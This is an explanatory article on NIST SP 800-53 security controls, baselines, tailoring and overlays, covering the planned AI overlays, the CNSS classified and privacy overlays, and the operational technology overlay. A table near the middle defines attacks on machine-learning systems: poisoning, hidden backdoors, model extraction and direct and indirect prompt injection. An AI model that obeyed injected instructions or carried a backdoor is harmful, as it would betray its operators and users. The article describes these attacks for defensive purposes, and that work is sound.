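# NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems

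## Security controls, baselines and overlays

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of safeguards, called controls, for computer systems and the organizations that run them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, first published it in 2005 and has revised it since. Some controls concern software, such as the rule that an account should have only the rights its user needs for work. Others concern locked rooms, staff training or contracts with suppliers. The companion volume SP 800-53B contains ready-made selections of controls for systems of differing importance, and a second companion, SP 800-53A, contains procedures for checking whether a control works.

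In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its SP 800-53 catalogue to artificial intelligence through overlays, which are reusable sets of adjustments to the controls. US authorities already use overlays for classified information, personal data and industrial control systems. The new project is called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* covers generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI development. Most of this work is still planned, and the only overlay text on the project's page is a partial outline for predictive AI from January 2026.

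### One control, part by part

The current catalogue builds on the fifth revision of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, including AC for access control, AU for audit and accountability, CM for configuration management, SI for system and information integrity, and SR for supply chain risk management. A control's identifier is its family code and a number. NIST numbers controls in the order it adds them, without ranking them, and does not reuse the number of a withdrawn control.

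NIST's own sample control is AU-4, Audit Storage Capacity. Audit records are log entries that show who did what on a system and when. The requirement is one sentence: "Allocate audit record storage capacity to accommodate [Assignment: organization-defined audit record retention requirements]." The bracketed text is an organization-defined parameter, a blank for the organization to fill in. An agency that has to keep its logs for a year would enter that period, which then becomes part of the control. Some blanks, called assignments, leave the value open, while others, called selections, offer a fixed list of choices.

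In the discussion below the requirement, NIST explains that sufficient storage makes it less likely that the logs run out of space and the system loses records. The discussion helps people implement the control but is not a requirement. NIST then lists nine related controls and the control enhancements, which add to the base control or strengthen it. AU-4 has one enhancement, AU-4(1), which requires the organization to move its audit records to a different system from the one under audit, at a frequency the organization sets. Organizations can select an enhancement only together with its base control.

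Recent releases of the catalogue add leading zeros to the numbers in control identifiers, so AU-4(1) becomes AU-04(01) and AC-6 becomes AC-06, but the identifiers still refer to the same controls.

With few exceptions, NIST wrote the controls to be neutral as to policy, technology and sector. AU-04 applies to a payroll server as well as a hospital scanner, and NIST does not have to rewrite it for each new kind of machine. But somebody has to work out what a control means for a given technology. For example, AU-04 does not specify whether an organization should keep the questions its staff put to a chatbot, or for how long.

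Federal agencies must use the catalogue. NIST attributes this requirement to the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which requires minimum controls for federal information and systems, and to Circular A-130 of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. The requirement also covers contractors and others who run a system on an agency's behalf. National security systems, such as those for intelligence work or military command, fall outside FISMA's requirements, although the committee that writes the rules for them draws on the same controls. Use of the catalogue is optional for state, local and tribal governments and private companies, but NIST encourages them to consider it.

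The catalogue's influence extends beyond the federal mandate. A state university system incorporated Release 5.2.0 into its own standards a week after NIST published it, according to Texas A&M System's *Updated Security Control Standards Catalog, September 2025* (2025). NIST states that organizations need not use the AI overlays.

### From an impact rating to a baseline

No organization needs every control in the catalogue. For federal systems, the starting point depends on how much harm a failure could do. Under Federal Information Processing Standard 199 (FIPS 199), an organization assesses how bad a loss of each of three security objectives could be: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can get it, integrity that nobody alters it improperly, and availability that people can get it when they need it. NIST's *Control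 Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) rates a limited adverse effect as low, a serious one as moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one as high.

A companion standard, FIPS 200, then turns the three ratings into one. The system takes the highest of them, which NIST calls the high water mark:

impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

In a hypothetical bus company's control room, staff use a computer system to follow buses on a map and send instructions to drivers. The buses' positions are public, so confidentiality rates low. False instructions or a failed map would seriously harm the service, so integrity and availability rate moderate. The whole system takes the highest of the three ratings and counts as moderate-impact, though this may overprotect the bus positions. NIST's reason for the rule is that the objectives depend on one another, so a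 breach of one usually affects the others. For example, someone who steals a password, which is a loss of confidentiality, can use it to change a record, which is a loss of integrity.

The impact level picks the baseline. SP 800-53B contains one security baseline for each level, in the form of tables that mark which controls and enhancements belong to it. There is also a privacy baseline, which applies at every impact level and which neither statute nor Circular A-130 obliges agencies to use. A few rows from the access control family show how the security baselines grow:

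| Control or enhancement | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-02 Account Management | yes | yes | yes |
| AC-02(05) Inactivity Logout | no | yes | yes |
| AC-02(12) Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage | no | no | yes |
| AC-03 Access Enforcement | yes | yes | yes |
| AC-03(02) Dual Authorization | no | no | no |
| AC-06 Least Privilege | no | yes | yes |
| AC-06(07) Review of User Privileges | no | yes | yes |

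Much of the catalogue is in no baseline, including dual authorization, which requires two people to approve an action. AC-04, which governs where information may flow within and between systems, has 30 enhancements still in force, and NIST assigns only one of them to a security baseline, the high one. Controls and enhancements outside the baselines apply only when someone chooses to add them.

NIST also states the assumptions behind the baselines. It assumes that systems are general-purpose, networked and used by more than one person, that their information stays useful for days or weeks, and that organizations have the staff and money to carry out the controls. The baselines do not account for malicious insiders, classified information, or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time). NIST expects organizations to adjust the baseline where these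 assumptions do not hold.

Assessors use SP 800-53A to determine whether the chosen controls work. The summary in *NIST SP 800-53A Rev 5* from ND-ISAC, an information-sharing body of the US defence industry, describes the volume as a methodology with a set of procedures for use at various phases of a system's life. An assessor compares the implementation with the catalogue's control statement, after its blanks have been filled in, and asks whether the organization has implemented the control correctly, whether it operates as intended and whether it produces the desired outcome. For AU-04 with a retention period of one year, an assessor might read the retention rule, ask the administrator how she calculated the space needed, and check how fast the disk is filling. If nobody has filled in the retention period, the assessor has no standard for judging whether the disk is large enough.

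Assessors have traditionally recorded each control as satisfied or not satisfied. NIST considers this a weakness because a single failed control may leave the overall protection intact. It suggests grouping controls by the capability they jointly provide, such as secure remote login, and judging how much a failure weakens the group.

### Tailoring and overlays

Adjusting a baseline is called tailoring, and NIST defines it by its activities. An organization tailors when it

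- designates common controls, which a system inherits from elsewhere, as when every system in a building relies on the same guarded entrance;
- applies scoping considerations, for example that rules about wireless networks do not concern a system without one;
- selects compensating controls, substitutes that give equivalent or comparable protection;
- assigns values to the organization-defined parameters;
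- supplements the baseline with further controls or enhancements;
- specifies in more detail how to implement a control.

An organization may not drop a control from a baseline arbitrarily, or drop one that law or federal policy requires. It records the reason for each removal in the system's security plan, which a responsible official has to approve. The decision may take cost and schedule into account, but it has to rest on an assessment of risk. NIST gives an example of a defensible removal for a system that rates moderate for confidentiality or integrity and low for availability. The system's owner might leave out CP-02(01), a contingency planning enhancement in the moderate baseline, because it supports only availability.

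NIST takes its definition of an overlay from Circular A-130. An overlay is "a specification of security or privacy controls, control enhancements, supplemental guidance" and other supporting information, used during tailoring to complement and further refine the security baselines. It may be more or less stringent than the baseline, and it can apply to many systems. Ordinary tailoring is done by the owner of one system for that system, a case for which NIST considers an overlay unsuitable. People who know a whole class of systems do the same work once for the class when they write an overlay. Some overlays for narrow circumstances, such as the protection of classified information, are independent of any baseline.

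"Any stakeholder or community of interest" may write a control overlay to add, modify or eliminate controls and identify parameter values, according to *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), NIST's introduction to the AI project. Under SP 800-53B, an overlay can also give guidance on interpreting controls for a particular technology or setting.

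To illustrate each operation, suppose a dozen bus companies write a joint overlay for their control rooms, all of which are moderate-impact. They take the five moderate entries from the table above: AC-02, AC-02(05), AC-03, AC-06 and AC-06(07). The overlay and its values are invented.

The companies worry that a dismissed or resentful employee could send drivers on false diversions. The moderate baseline does not account for malicious insiders, so they add AC-02(12), Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage, from the high baseline. AC-02(12) requires the base control AC-02, which the moderate baseline already includes.

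The companies remove the enhancement AC-02(05), which requires users to log out when they expect to be inactive, and record their reason. A controller may watch the map for an hour without touching the keyboard, and a blank screen at the wrong moment could put passengers at risk. Because an unattended open session is still dangerous, the companies specify a compensating control, a locked room that only controllers on shift may enter. NIST gives a similar example, in which extra physical security replaces a device lock for certain real-time work.

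An overlay can fill in a control's parameters. AC-06(07) requires a review of users' privileges but doesn't specify how often. The twelve companies set the frequency to every 90 days in their overlay. A company that adopts the overlay no longer has to choose a frequency, and an assessor can hold all twelve to the same one.

An overlay can alter a control's text. The discussion of AC-03, Access Enforcement, covers systems in general. The companies leave the requirement unchanged but rewrite the discussion to cover a situation specific to them, in which one company's controllers take over a neighbour's routes for a night and need temporary access to its map.

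An overlay can add guidance to a control. AC-06, for example, requires least privilege but does not define job roles, so the companies add a note specifying that controllers may send instructions, trainees may only watch, and only supervisors may delete a recorded instruction.

The overlay thus changes one of the five starting controls and adds a locked door, a fixed interval and two explanations. Each company still tailors the result to its own system, though overlays narrow the choices it can make.

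Of the changes an overlay can make, altering a control's text has the least clear limits. NIST allows an overlay to "modify" controls, and its outline for overlay authors mentions changes to the discussion as well as guidance that extends what a control does or alters the strength of its mechanism. In the same volume, NIST cautions organizations against changing a base control's intent or original language when they add implementation detail. The two passages are consistent if overlay authors make most of their changes in the discussion, the parameters and separate guidance, and leave the wording of the requirement alone.

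On that reading, a bus company that ignores the rewritten discussion of AC-03 could still pass on AC-03, because assessors measure against the completed control statement. One that reviews privileges once a year would fail on AC-06(07). The form of an overlay's content therefore matters a great deal. Assessors can test a new parameter value or an added enhancement, but new explanation is mostly useful to the implementer.

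NIST also offers an optional outline for an overlay document. The outline lists, in order, identification (including the version of SP 800-53 used), the characteristics of the systems covered, criteria for deciding whether the overlay applies, a summary, the control specifications with their justifications, advice on further tailoring, definitions, and any other instructions. The tailoring advice is important because several overlays can apply to one system and their specifications can conflict. For the same reason, NIST warns that widely divergent overlays on a single topic may do more harm than good.

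### A change to the catalogue: Release 5.2.0

An overlay leaves the catalogue unchanged. NIST changes the catalogue itself through a separate process, as it did with Release 5.2.0 on 27 August 2025, thirteen days after the proposal for AI overlays. That release responded to Executive Order 14306 on the nation's cybersecurity and aimed to improve the security and reliability of software updates and patches. NIST's *Draft SP 800-53 Controls on Secure and Reliable Patches Available for Comment* (2025) opened the proposed changes to public comment on 22 July for two weeks, a period NIST called expedited.

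NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a running record, lists the resulting changes by identifier. NIST added one control, SA-24, and two enhancements, SA-15(13) and SI-02(07), each with its own assessment procedure. It revised the enhancement SI-07(12) and updated the discussion of six more entries, including SA-08 and SI-02. The remaining changes are to lists of related controls. The new text is now part of the catalogue for everyone who uses it. By contrast, the hypothetical overlay that removes AC-02(05) affects only the companies that adopt it and leaves the catalogue unchanged.

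The release did not change the baselines, although NIST (2025) reissued SP 800-53B for consistency. SA-24 and the two new enhancements are therefore not in any baseline, so a low, moderate or high rating does not select them. An organization gets them by selecting them itself or by adopting an overlay that includes them. NIST also treats changes to SP 800-53 as a reason to update overlays, so overlay authors have to keep up with the releases.

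Changes to the control catalogue may come faster than before. Along with Release 5.2.0, NIST adopted a process that lets anyone suggest a change to the controls at any time. In the agency's news release (NIST, 2025), Victoria Pillitteri, who also presents the AI project, said NIST was trying to keep the controls "agile". In principle, NIST could have used this process to write new controls for AI. Pillitteri and Vassilev explain that overlays are preferred because they expect the controls for AI systems to largely resemble those for any other software. If they are right, organizations mostly need help selecting and interpreting existing controls for AI, which overlays can provide. A risk that no existing control addresses would be a reason to change the catalogue.

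### Names for attacks on AI systems

Choosing controls for an AI system requires identifying what they should guard against. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2e2025, provides a vocabulary for this and gives each type of attack an identifier. Here, a model is the part of an AI system that has learned from data, training is the process by which it learns, and a prompt is the text that a user or program gives a language model.

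| Attack | Identifier | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | NISTAML.022 | The attacker alters an input, often imperceptibly, so that a finished model misjudges it. |
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | The attacker inserts or changes training data so that the model learns badly. |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011, NISTAML.026 | The attacker tampers with the model itself, for instance with its learned numerical values. |
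| Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | The attacker puts many queries to a model in order to reconstruct it or learn how it is built. |
| Membership inference | NISTAML.033 | The attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. |
| Direct prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | The attacker, acting as a user, writes a prompt that overrides the instructions of the system's operator. |
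| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will later read on someone else's behalf. |

Model poisoning has two identifiers because NIST groups attacks by the attacker's aim. Tampering with a model to make it useless is an attack on availability, while tampering with it to make it give particular wrong answers is an attack on integrity. Pillitteri and Vassilev mention both effects, noting that a corrupted model may perform worse overall or contain a hidden backdoor, a flaw that stays dormant until the attacker supplies the right trigger.

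## The overlays for classified information and personal data

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) writes the rules for US national security systems, such as those for intelligence work and military command. Its rulebook for choosing controls is CNSS Instruction 1253 (CNSSI 1253). The current edition, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), replaced *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014). The committee issued a Classified Information Overlay in 2014 and a Privacy Overlay in 2015, both under the 2014 edition.

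CNSS publishes each overlay as a separate attachment to an appendix of the instruction, so it can revise one overlay without reissuing the whole instruction. It advises organizations to check its website for new versions.

### How national security systems get their controls

CNSS adopts NIST's catalogue and builds on NIST's baselines, but its own instruction takes precedence for national security systems wherever the two differ. They differ first in how they rate a system. NIST reduces the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability to the highest of the three, while CNSS keeps them apart. For each objective, a system takes the highest rating among the types of information it holds:

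system's confidentiality rating = max(confidentiality ratings of its information types)

The same rule applies to integrity and availability. Suppose a military depot's computer holds a delivery schedule and a file of notes on the drivers. The schedule rates low for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and high for availability. The notes rate moderate for confidentiality and low for integrity and availability. The system's rating is moderate-moderate-high, which CNSS writes as M-M-H.

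NIST's rule would make the depot's whole system high-impact, so the depot would start from the high baseline even for controls that only keep information secret. Under CNSS's rule, it starts from the moderate level for confidentiality and integrity and the high level for availability. The levels can differ because CNSS's tables record which objectives each control serves. CNSS expects this finer selection to reduce the tailoring owners do afterwards.

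CNSS adds controls to NIST's baselines to address threats that the baselines leave out. It assumes that insider threats exist in the organizations it covers, and that skilled attackers are targeting their systems and may already be inside them. CNSS describes the expanded baselines as minimal protection against these threats.

The enlarged baselines do not address classified information, information that law or policy specially protects, or links between systems in different security domains (groups of systems under a single security policy). For these, CNSS refers readers to its overlays, which it calls "a form of bulk tailoring". They include overlays for classified information, personal information, space platforms and intelligence systems.

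### The notation

An overlay may have something to say about hundreds of controls, so its authors need a compact way to record their decisions. CNSS gave them a template to keep the format consistent. The Department of Commerce later adapted the Privacy Overlay to its own systems, and the Department of Commerce's *Implementing Privacy Overlays* lists six symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| + | Select the control. |
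| -- | Do not select the control. |
| E | The overlay extends the control. |
| G | The overlay gives supplemental guidance, which may include advice on tailoring. |
| V | The overlay sets a value for an organization-defined parameter. |
| R | A law or regulation affects the selection of the control, or the control helps to meet a legal requirement. |

An entry can combine several symbols. The entry for AC-02, Account Management, is "+EGVR" for personal data of low, moderate or high sensitivity. An organization with such data has to select AC-02, implement an extension to it, and use the overlay's value for a parameter. The overlay also provides guidance and at least one legal reference.

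AC-02(13), which requires an organization to disable the accounts of people who pose a significant risk, has the shorter entry "+R". This means the overlay selects the enhancement and cites a law for it but does not change its content.

The entry for AC-02(09), which restricts the use of shared and group accounts, is "GVR" at all three levels. The entry has no plus sign or dashes, so the overlay neither requires nor excludes the enhancement. But an organization that implements AC-02(09) for some other reason should follow the overlay's guidance and value, because how it implements the enhancement affects privacy.

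AC-02(08) concerns accounts that a system creates and manages automatically while it is running. Its entry is "--R" for data of moderate or high sensitivity. The Commerce Department explains that legal references prohibit selecting it for such data and for protected health information. One plausible reason is that automatic account creation could give a new user access to personal records before anyone has decided whether that person needs to see them.

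An extension is closer to a new requirement than to guidance. CNSS defines it as a statement that extends a control's basic capability, for instance by adding functions or changing the strength of the mechanism. The overlay's extensions were to be submitted to NIST for future versions of the catalogue. If NIST accepted one, a rule written for personal data in national security systems would become available to every user of SP 800-53.

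CNSS uses some of the same symbols in its baselines, where an X marks a control from NIST's baselines and a plus sign or two dashes marks CNSS's own decision.

### The Classified Information Overlay

Some national security systems (NSS) hold no classified information, since a system can also qualify through its role in, for example, military command. CNSS therefore has reason to keep the controls for classified information in an overlay rather than in the general baselines. The original overlay, dated 9 May 2014, was Attachment 5 to Appendix F of the 2014 instruction, according to the reference list in NIST's *Closed Isolated Network Overlay*. The 2022 instruction refers to a "Classified NSS Overlay".

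Every CNSS overlay has a section of applicability questions that determine whether a system needs the overlay. For classified information, the 2022 instruction describes the relevant situation as a system processing, storing or transmitting such information. This includes a relay that passes on a classified message without keeping a copy.

Agencies can put such questions on a form. The U.S. Air Force's *AF Information Technology Categorization and Selection Checklist v2.0* includes a yes-or-no question about whether a system processes, stores or transmits information from intelligence, surveillance or reconnaissance. If the answer is yes, the Intelligence Overlay is required.

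CNSS makes the application of every applicable overlay a mandatory step in tailoring. The owner of a system with classified information therefore has no choice about whether to use the overlay for it. The general rules of the instruction limit the owner's other choices too:

- The owner of the information sets its impact level, and that person may work for a different organization from the one that runs the system.
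- Managers may not change a system's rating because they want stricter or milder controls. They have to make such changes through tailoring and give reasons.
- As under NIST's rules, nobody may tailor out a control that law or policy requires.
- A lack of money or staff does not justify removing a control.

Policy on classified information comes partly from Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which covers classified national security information in general, and Executive Order 13587 of 2011, which covers the security of classified networks and the sharing of information on them. A system owner cannot waive a control that either order requires, even if the risk to that system seems small.

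CNSS has a stricter rule about cost than NIST, which lets organizations consider cost when deciding whether to remove a control. CNSS also lets owners look for controls that add unnecessary complexity or long-term cost, but a control still applies even if the organization cannot afford it. The organization must document the shortfall so that senior officials can decide what to do about the risk.

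NIST's catalogue includes enhancements suited to such an overlay, such as PS-03(01), which requires organizations to verify that people who use a system with classified information have the right clearance for the information they can access. NIST does not include it in any baseline because most federal systems hold no classified information. An overlay that selected PS-03(01) and cited an executive order for it would mark it "+R". This "+R" entry is hypothetical and does not come from CNSS's overlay.

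System owners can still make the other usual tailoring choices, such as filling in parameters that no overlay has set. The NIST overlay for closed isolated networks, which draws on the Classified Information Overlay, likewise allows owners to tailor its specifications to a particular network.

### The Privacy Overlay

The Privacy Overlay consists of four overlays in one document, Attachment 6 to the same appendix. Three are for personally identifiable information (PII) of low, moderate and high sensitivity, and the fourth is for health information. A "Tiger Team" of federal privacy and security professionals spent three and a half years on them, according to *Need a Way to Talk to Security?*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. All CNSS member agencies have to use the overlays.

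The title of that article refers to a practical difficulty. Privacy officers and security engineers usually have different training, and neither group knows the other's requirements well. The overlays therefore include explanations for both groups, who are expected to work together from the start of a system's development because adding privacy protections to a finished system costs more.

All four overlays are independent of any baseline, so an organization can apply them to whichever baseline its system uses. NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview* allows such overlays. NIST's planned AI overlays use the same mechanism as the CNSS overlays, but they are optional and CNSS does not write them.

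An organization works through four questions to find out which of the privacy overlays it needs:

1. Does the system contain PII? If not, none of the overlays applies.
2. Does the exception for business contact information cover everything personal in the system? If so, again none applies.
3. Is the "PII confidentiality impact level" low, moderate or high? The answer selects one of the first three overlays.
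4. Is the organization subject to the federal health privacy law, and does the system hold health information that the law protects? If both are true, the health overlay applies as well.

The second question is about what the Department of Commerce calls the Rolodex Exception. It covers people's names, the names of business organizations, and business addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, as long as people use them only for ordinary business contact. An office roster would normally qualify, but the same names on a list of people under investigation for fraud would not, because the context makes them sensitive. A business phone number that is also someone's personal number also needs further review.

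The exception removes only the privacy overlays. If a roster of names is also classified, the organization still has to meet the requirements for classified information.

#### Sensitivity and the level

The overlays take the PII confidentiality impact level from NIST SP 800-122, a guide to protecting personal data. The level rates the harm that people or the organization could suffer if someone improperly saw, used or disclosed the data. SP 800-122 directs organizations to consider how easily the data identify someone, how many people they concern, how sensitive the individual fields are, how the organization uses the data, what legal duties of confidentiality apply, and who can access the data and from where.

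This level is separate from the system's confidentiality rating, which helps select the security baseline. For example, a system might hold trade secrets whose loss would be catastrophic and a few staff records whose exposure would do little harm. Its confidentiality rating would be high, but its PII level would be low. The two can still influence each other, and the U.S. Air Force form describes the PII level as a significant contributor to the confidentiality rating.

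Despite its name, the PII confidentiality impact level selects controls for more than secrecy. The overlays also take into account integrity, availability and the Fair Information Practice Principles, a long-standing set of privacy norms. For example, a wrong entry in a personnel file can damage someone's career even if no outsider ever reads it.

Some agencies included the decision about the Privacy Overlay in a system's initial rating. A Defense Health Agency instruction (2015) lists it as another item for staff to determine, directly after the ratings for integrity and availability.

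#### Health information

The fourth overlay covers protected health information (PHI), a category under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). HIPAA applies to health plans, clearinghouses that process health data, health care providers that send certain transactions electronically, and business associates that handle PHI for any of them. Medical information held by any other organization is still PII and may raise the PII level, but it does not require the health overlay.

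An organization with protected health information (PHI) applies two of the four overlays, the one for its data's sensitivity level and the health overlay. The two can have different entries for the same control. AC-01, which requires a policy and procedures for access control, has the entry "+GR" at all three sensitivity levels and "+ER" in the health column. A clinic system would combine guidance from the sensitivity overlay with an extension from the health overlay.

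HIPAA's Security Rule also makes some measures "addressable", a term that is easy to misread as optional. The organization must first decide whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances, considering its risk analysis, existing safeguards and the cost. If it is, the organization must implement it. If not, the organization must implement an equivalent alternative where a reasonable one exists, and may do without both only where none does. It must document its decision and the factors it considered.

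The health overlay therefore lets organizations consider cost in some decisions where CNSS's general tailoring rules leave little room to do so. This flexibility comes from the Security Rule and applies only to controls that the overlay marks as addressable.

#### Laws and single controls

Privacy statutes seldom mention particular security controls. The Privacy Act of 1974, for example, requires agencies to have "appropriate administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" for their records on individuals, which is too general for an engineer to use in configuring a server. The overlays link these legal duties to specific controls in NIST's catalogue. For each R in the table, the detailed text on that control cites at least one law or regulation.

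The link is useful when someone wants to remove a control. An engineer might otherwise drop AC-02(13) as an ordinary security measure that a small office does not need, but she knows from the R in the table to look up the legal reference and consult the privacy office first. An R can mean either that the law demands the control or that the control merely helps to meet a legal requirement.

An organization can implement every control in the overlays and still have a privacy problem. The overlays do not supersede the law or replace the privacy impact assessment, a separate analysis of how a system affects people. They also do not cover harm from a system that works as intended. For example, if an employer tracks its staff's movements all day, the overlays can help protect the records from theft, but they do not address whether the employer should be tracking people.

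### A worked example

Suppose an office in the Commerce Department keeps files on disciplinary cases against its employees, including home addresses, allegations, witness statements and findings. The office rates the system that stores these files moderate for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and starts from NIST's moderate baseline.

The system contains PII, and the files go far beyond business contact details, so the exception does not apply. Disclosure could seriously harm the people in the files, so the office sets the PII level at moderate. Some files mention an illness, but the office does not apply the health overlay because it is not subject to HIPAA.

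The table compares part of the access control family in NIST's current moderate baseline with the entries in the Commerce Department's version of the overlay.

| Control or enhancement | In the moderate baseline | Overlay entry | Result for the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-02 Account Management | yes | +EGVR | Stays, with an extension, guidance and a set value |
| AC-02(08) Dynamic Account Management | no | --R | The office may not add it |
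| AC-02(09) Restrictions on Use of Shared and Group Accounts | no | GVR | Optional, with guidance and a set value if the office uses it |
| AC-02(13) Disable Accounts for High-Risk Individuals | yes | +R | Stays, now with a legal reference |
| AC-03 Access Enforcement | yes | +EGR | Stays, with an extension and guidance |
| AC-03(09) Controlled Release | no | +EVR | Added, with an extension and a set value |
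| AC-04 Information Flow Enforcement | yes | +GR | Stays, with guidance |
| AC-04(15) Detection of Unsanctioned Information | no | +GR | Added, with guidance |
| AC-06 Least Privilege | yes | +GR | Stays, with guidance |

The overlay adds two enhancements that are in no NIST baseline, both for information that leaves the system. AC-03(09) allows the office to release information to an outside system only if that system provides specified protections. If a lawyer in another agency asks for a case file, the office must first establish how her agency will protect it. AC-04(15) requires the office to examine information on its way to another security domain and block anything that should not go there, such as a witness's home address in a statistical report.

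Most of the remaining controls were already in the baseline. The overlay adds detail to them, and its legal references make them harder to remove. It also rules out letting the office's software create accounts automatically for visiting investigators, so the office would have to set up those accounts another way.

### When two overlays conflict

Several overlays can apply to one system, and their requirements are usually cumulative. If two overlays select AC-06, the organization implements it once and follows the guidance in both. Different parameter values are often compatible too. If one overlay requires privilege reviews every 30 days and another requires them every 90 days, the organization can comply with both by reviewing privileges every 30 days.

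Other combinations are impossible to satisfy. For example, one overlay might require an organization to keep its audit logs for five years to trace spies, while another requires it to delete personal data after one year. The logs contain users' names, so both rules apply to them.

CNSS assigns conflicts over applying or removing a control to the authorizing official (the senior person who accepts the risk of operating the system) and the senior agency official for privacy (who is responsible for how the agency handles personal data). These officials, or people they designate, resolve the conflict together with the information owner, the system owner and those who manage risk for the whole organization.

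A legal reference can narrow the officials' choice when overlays conflict. For example, a hypothetical overlay for disaster relief selects AC-02(08), automatic account management, because helpers from other agencies arrive at short notice and need access within minutes. The system also holds sensitive data about survivors, so the Privacy Overlay applies too, and it excludes AC-02(08) and cites the law. Because the exclusion is based on law, the officials cannot just choose the relief overlay. They could move the survivors' data to a separate system with its own accounts, or have staff approve a pool of helpers before a disaster happens. They have to record their decision and the reasons for it in the system's security and privacy plans.

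A security control can also create a privacy risk even when no overlays conflict. CNSS's example is PE-06(03), which calls for video surveillance of a facility. The cameras help protect equipment, but they also record what people do. The 2022 instruction adds a column to the control tables that marks such controls. Before an organization implements a marked control, the system owner has to consult the privacy official. They can then discuss where the cameras point and how long recordings are kept while the plans are still easy to change.

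### The Privacy Overlay after Revision 5

The Privacy Overlay was based on Revision 4 of SP 800-53, which kept privacy controls in a separate appendix. In Revision 5, NIST merged them into the main catalogue, partly through a new family, PT, for the processing of personal data. SP 800-53B then added a privacy baseline. CNSS kept the overlay for a narrower purpose, although these changes might have made its earlier role of bringing privacy controls to security engineers seem redundant.

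In its 2022 instruction, CNSS splits privacy controls between a baseline and overlays. Its privacy baseline applies to every national security system and contains the controls an agency needs to manage privacy risks across the enterprise. CNSS moved the controls that make sense only for a system with personal data from NIST's privacy baseline to the Privacy Overlay. A system that processes PII needs both the CNSS baseline and the overlay. CNSS notes that privacy is the only subject for which it has both a baseline and overlays.

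The senior privacy official or a designee must approve any decision about whether a system processes PII, so system owners cannot avoid the overlay by declaring that their data are not personal.

The Privacy Overlay now applies very widely. CNSS notes that user accounts and logs of user activity can contain personal data. If an organization needs those accounts and logs for accountability, security or counterintelligence, it has to apply a privacy overlay. The baseline alone is enough only for systems that process no PII and have no user accounts or associated logs, and few ordinary office systems qualify. Overlays are normally meant for a special class of systems, but this rule makes the Privacy Overlay almost a second baseline that varies mainly with the sensitivity of the data.

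The level can also change during a system's life. CNSS warns that an organization may need a stricter privacy overlay if it starts to collect more data, combines data sets or finds a new use for them. The office with the disciplinary files, for example, would have to reconsider its moderate level if it began to store the names of confidential informants.

The Commerce Department's version cites Revision 4, so anyone who uses it with the current catalogue has to translate some of it. A few of its entries no longer match a control in force. For example, it selects AC-04(18), which required systems to bind security labels to information, but NIST withdrew that enhancement in Revision 5 and incorporated its content into AC-16. The old privacy appendix also had its own identifiers, and the control corresponding to TR-1, Privacy Notice, is now PT-05.

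## The overlay for industrial control systems

NIST has written its own overlay for operational technology (OT), in Appendix F of Special Publication 800-82, Revision 3, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). OT means programmable systems that monitor or change something in the physical world, such as the equipment that controls pumps, production lines and heating systems. It includes industrial control systems, building automation, transport systems and the electronic systems that control entry to buildings.

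The OT overlay applies to a system because of its technology, as the AI overlays are meant to, whereas the Classified Information Overlay and the Privacy Overlay apply because of the information a system holds. CNSS has also used the technology-based approach in its *Industrial Control Systems Overlay*, which applies to what CNSS calls platform IT, or computing that is part of special-purpose equipment.

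NIST was adapting its catalogue to control systems before it wrote overlays. In January 2008, outside the usual two-year cycle, it replaced an appendix of SP 800-53 with new guidelines for these systems, according to Route Fifty's *New guides for industrial control systems* (2008). The first overlay appeared in June 2015 in *Guide to Industrial Control Systems (ICS) Security* (Stouffer, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2015), which tailored Revision 4 of the catalogue for low-, moderate- and high-impact control systems. NIST explained that these systems' performance, reliability and safety requirements often call for changes to standards written for ordinary IT. The 2023 edition replaced that overlay with one based on Revision 5 and widened the scope from industrial control systems to all operational technology (OT).

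NIST prepared the overlay for federal agencies, and other organizations may use it voluntarily. It leaves out the controls that appear only in the privacy baseline, because their relevance depends on the sector and the organization.

### Why ordinary controls can disrupt a plant

Many OT systems run continuously, depend on precise timing and have little spare computing power, so a safeguard that would only inconvenience an office worker can interfere with a physical process.

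Vulnerability scanning is one example. An active scan sends messages to the devices on a network and examines their replies. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs a machine, may react badly to unexpected messages. Stouffer and colleagues warn that active scans can make devices unstable or disturb the process they control, which may affect safety. A passive scan only monitors existing traffic, but it often takes days and cannot find a device that is not communicating.

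Patching is also difficult because a plant may have to wait for its next planned shutdown to restart a computer, whereas an office can usually restart one overnight. OT software is tightly coupled to the equipment, so each change needs expensive testing, and operators often depend on the vendor to confirm that a patch will not break anything. Some equipment runs an operating system that its vendor no longer maintains, so a patch may never arrive.

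Locks and log-ins can be dangerous in an emergency. AC-11, Device Lock, which is in NIST's moderate and high baselines, makes users log in again after a period of inactivity. If the pressure in a tank rises suddenly, an operator may not have time to type a password. The guide advises organizations not to let identification or authentication requirements hamper local emergency actions. Its list of OT vulnerabilities includes access controls that prevent an operator from taking corrective action.

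In a bulletin on the earlier edition, NIST (2015) recommends that control engineers, system operators and IT security staff work together on such questions. It also advises IT staff to understand how a security method affects reliability before deploying it.

### Three controls in the overlay

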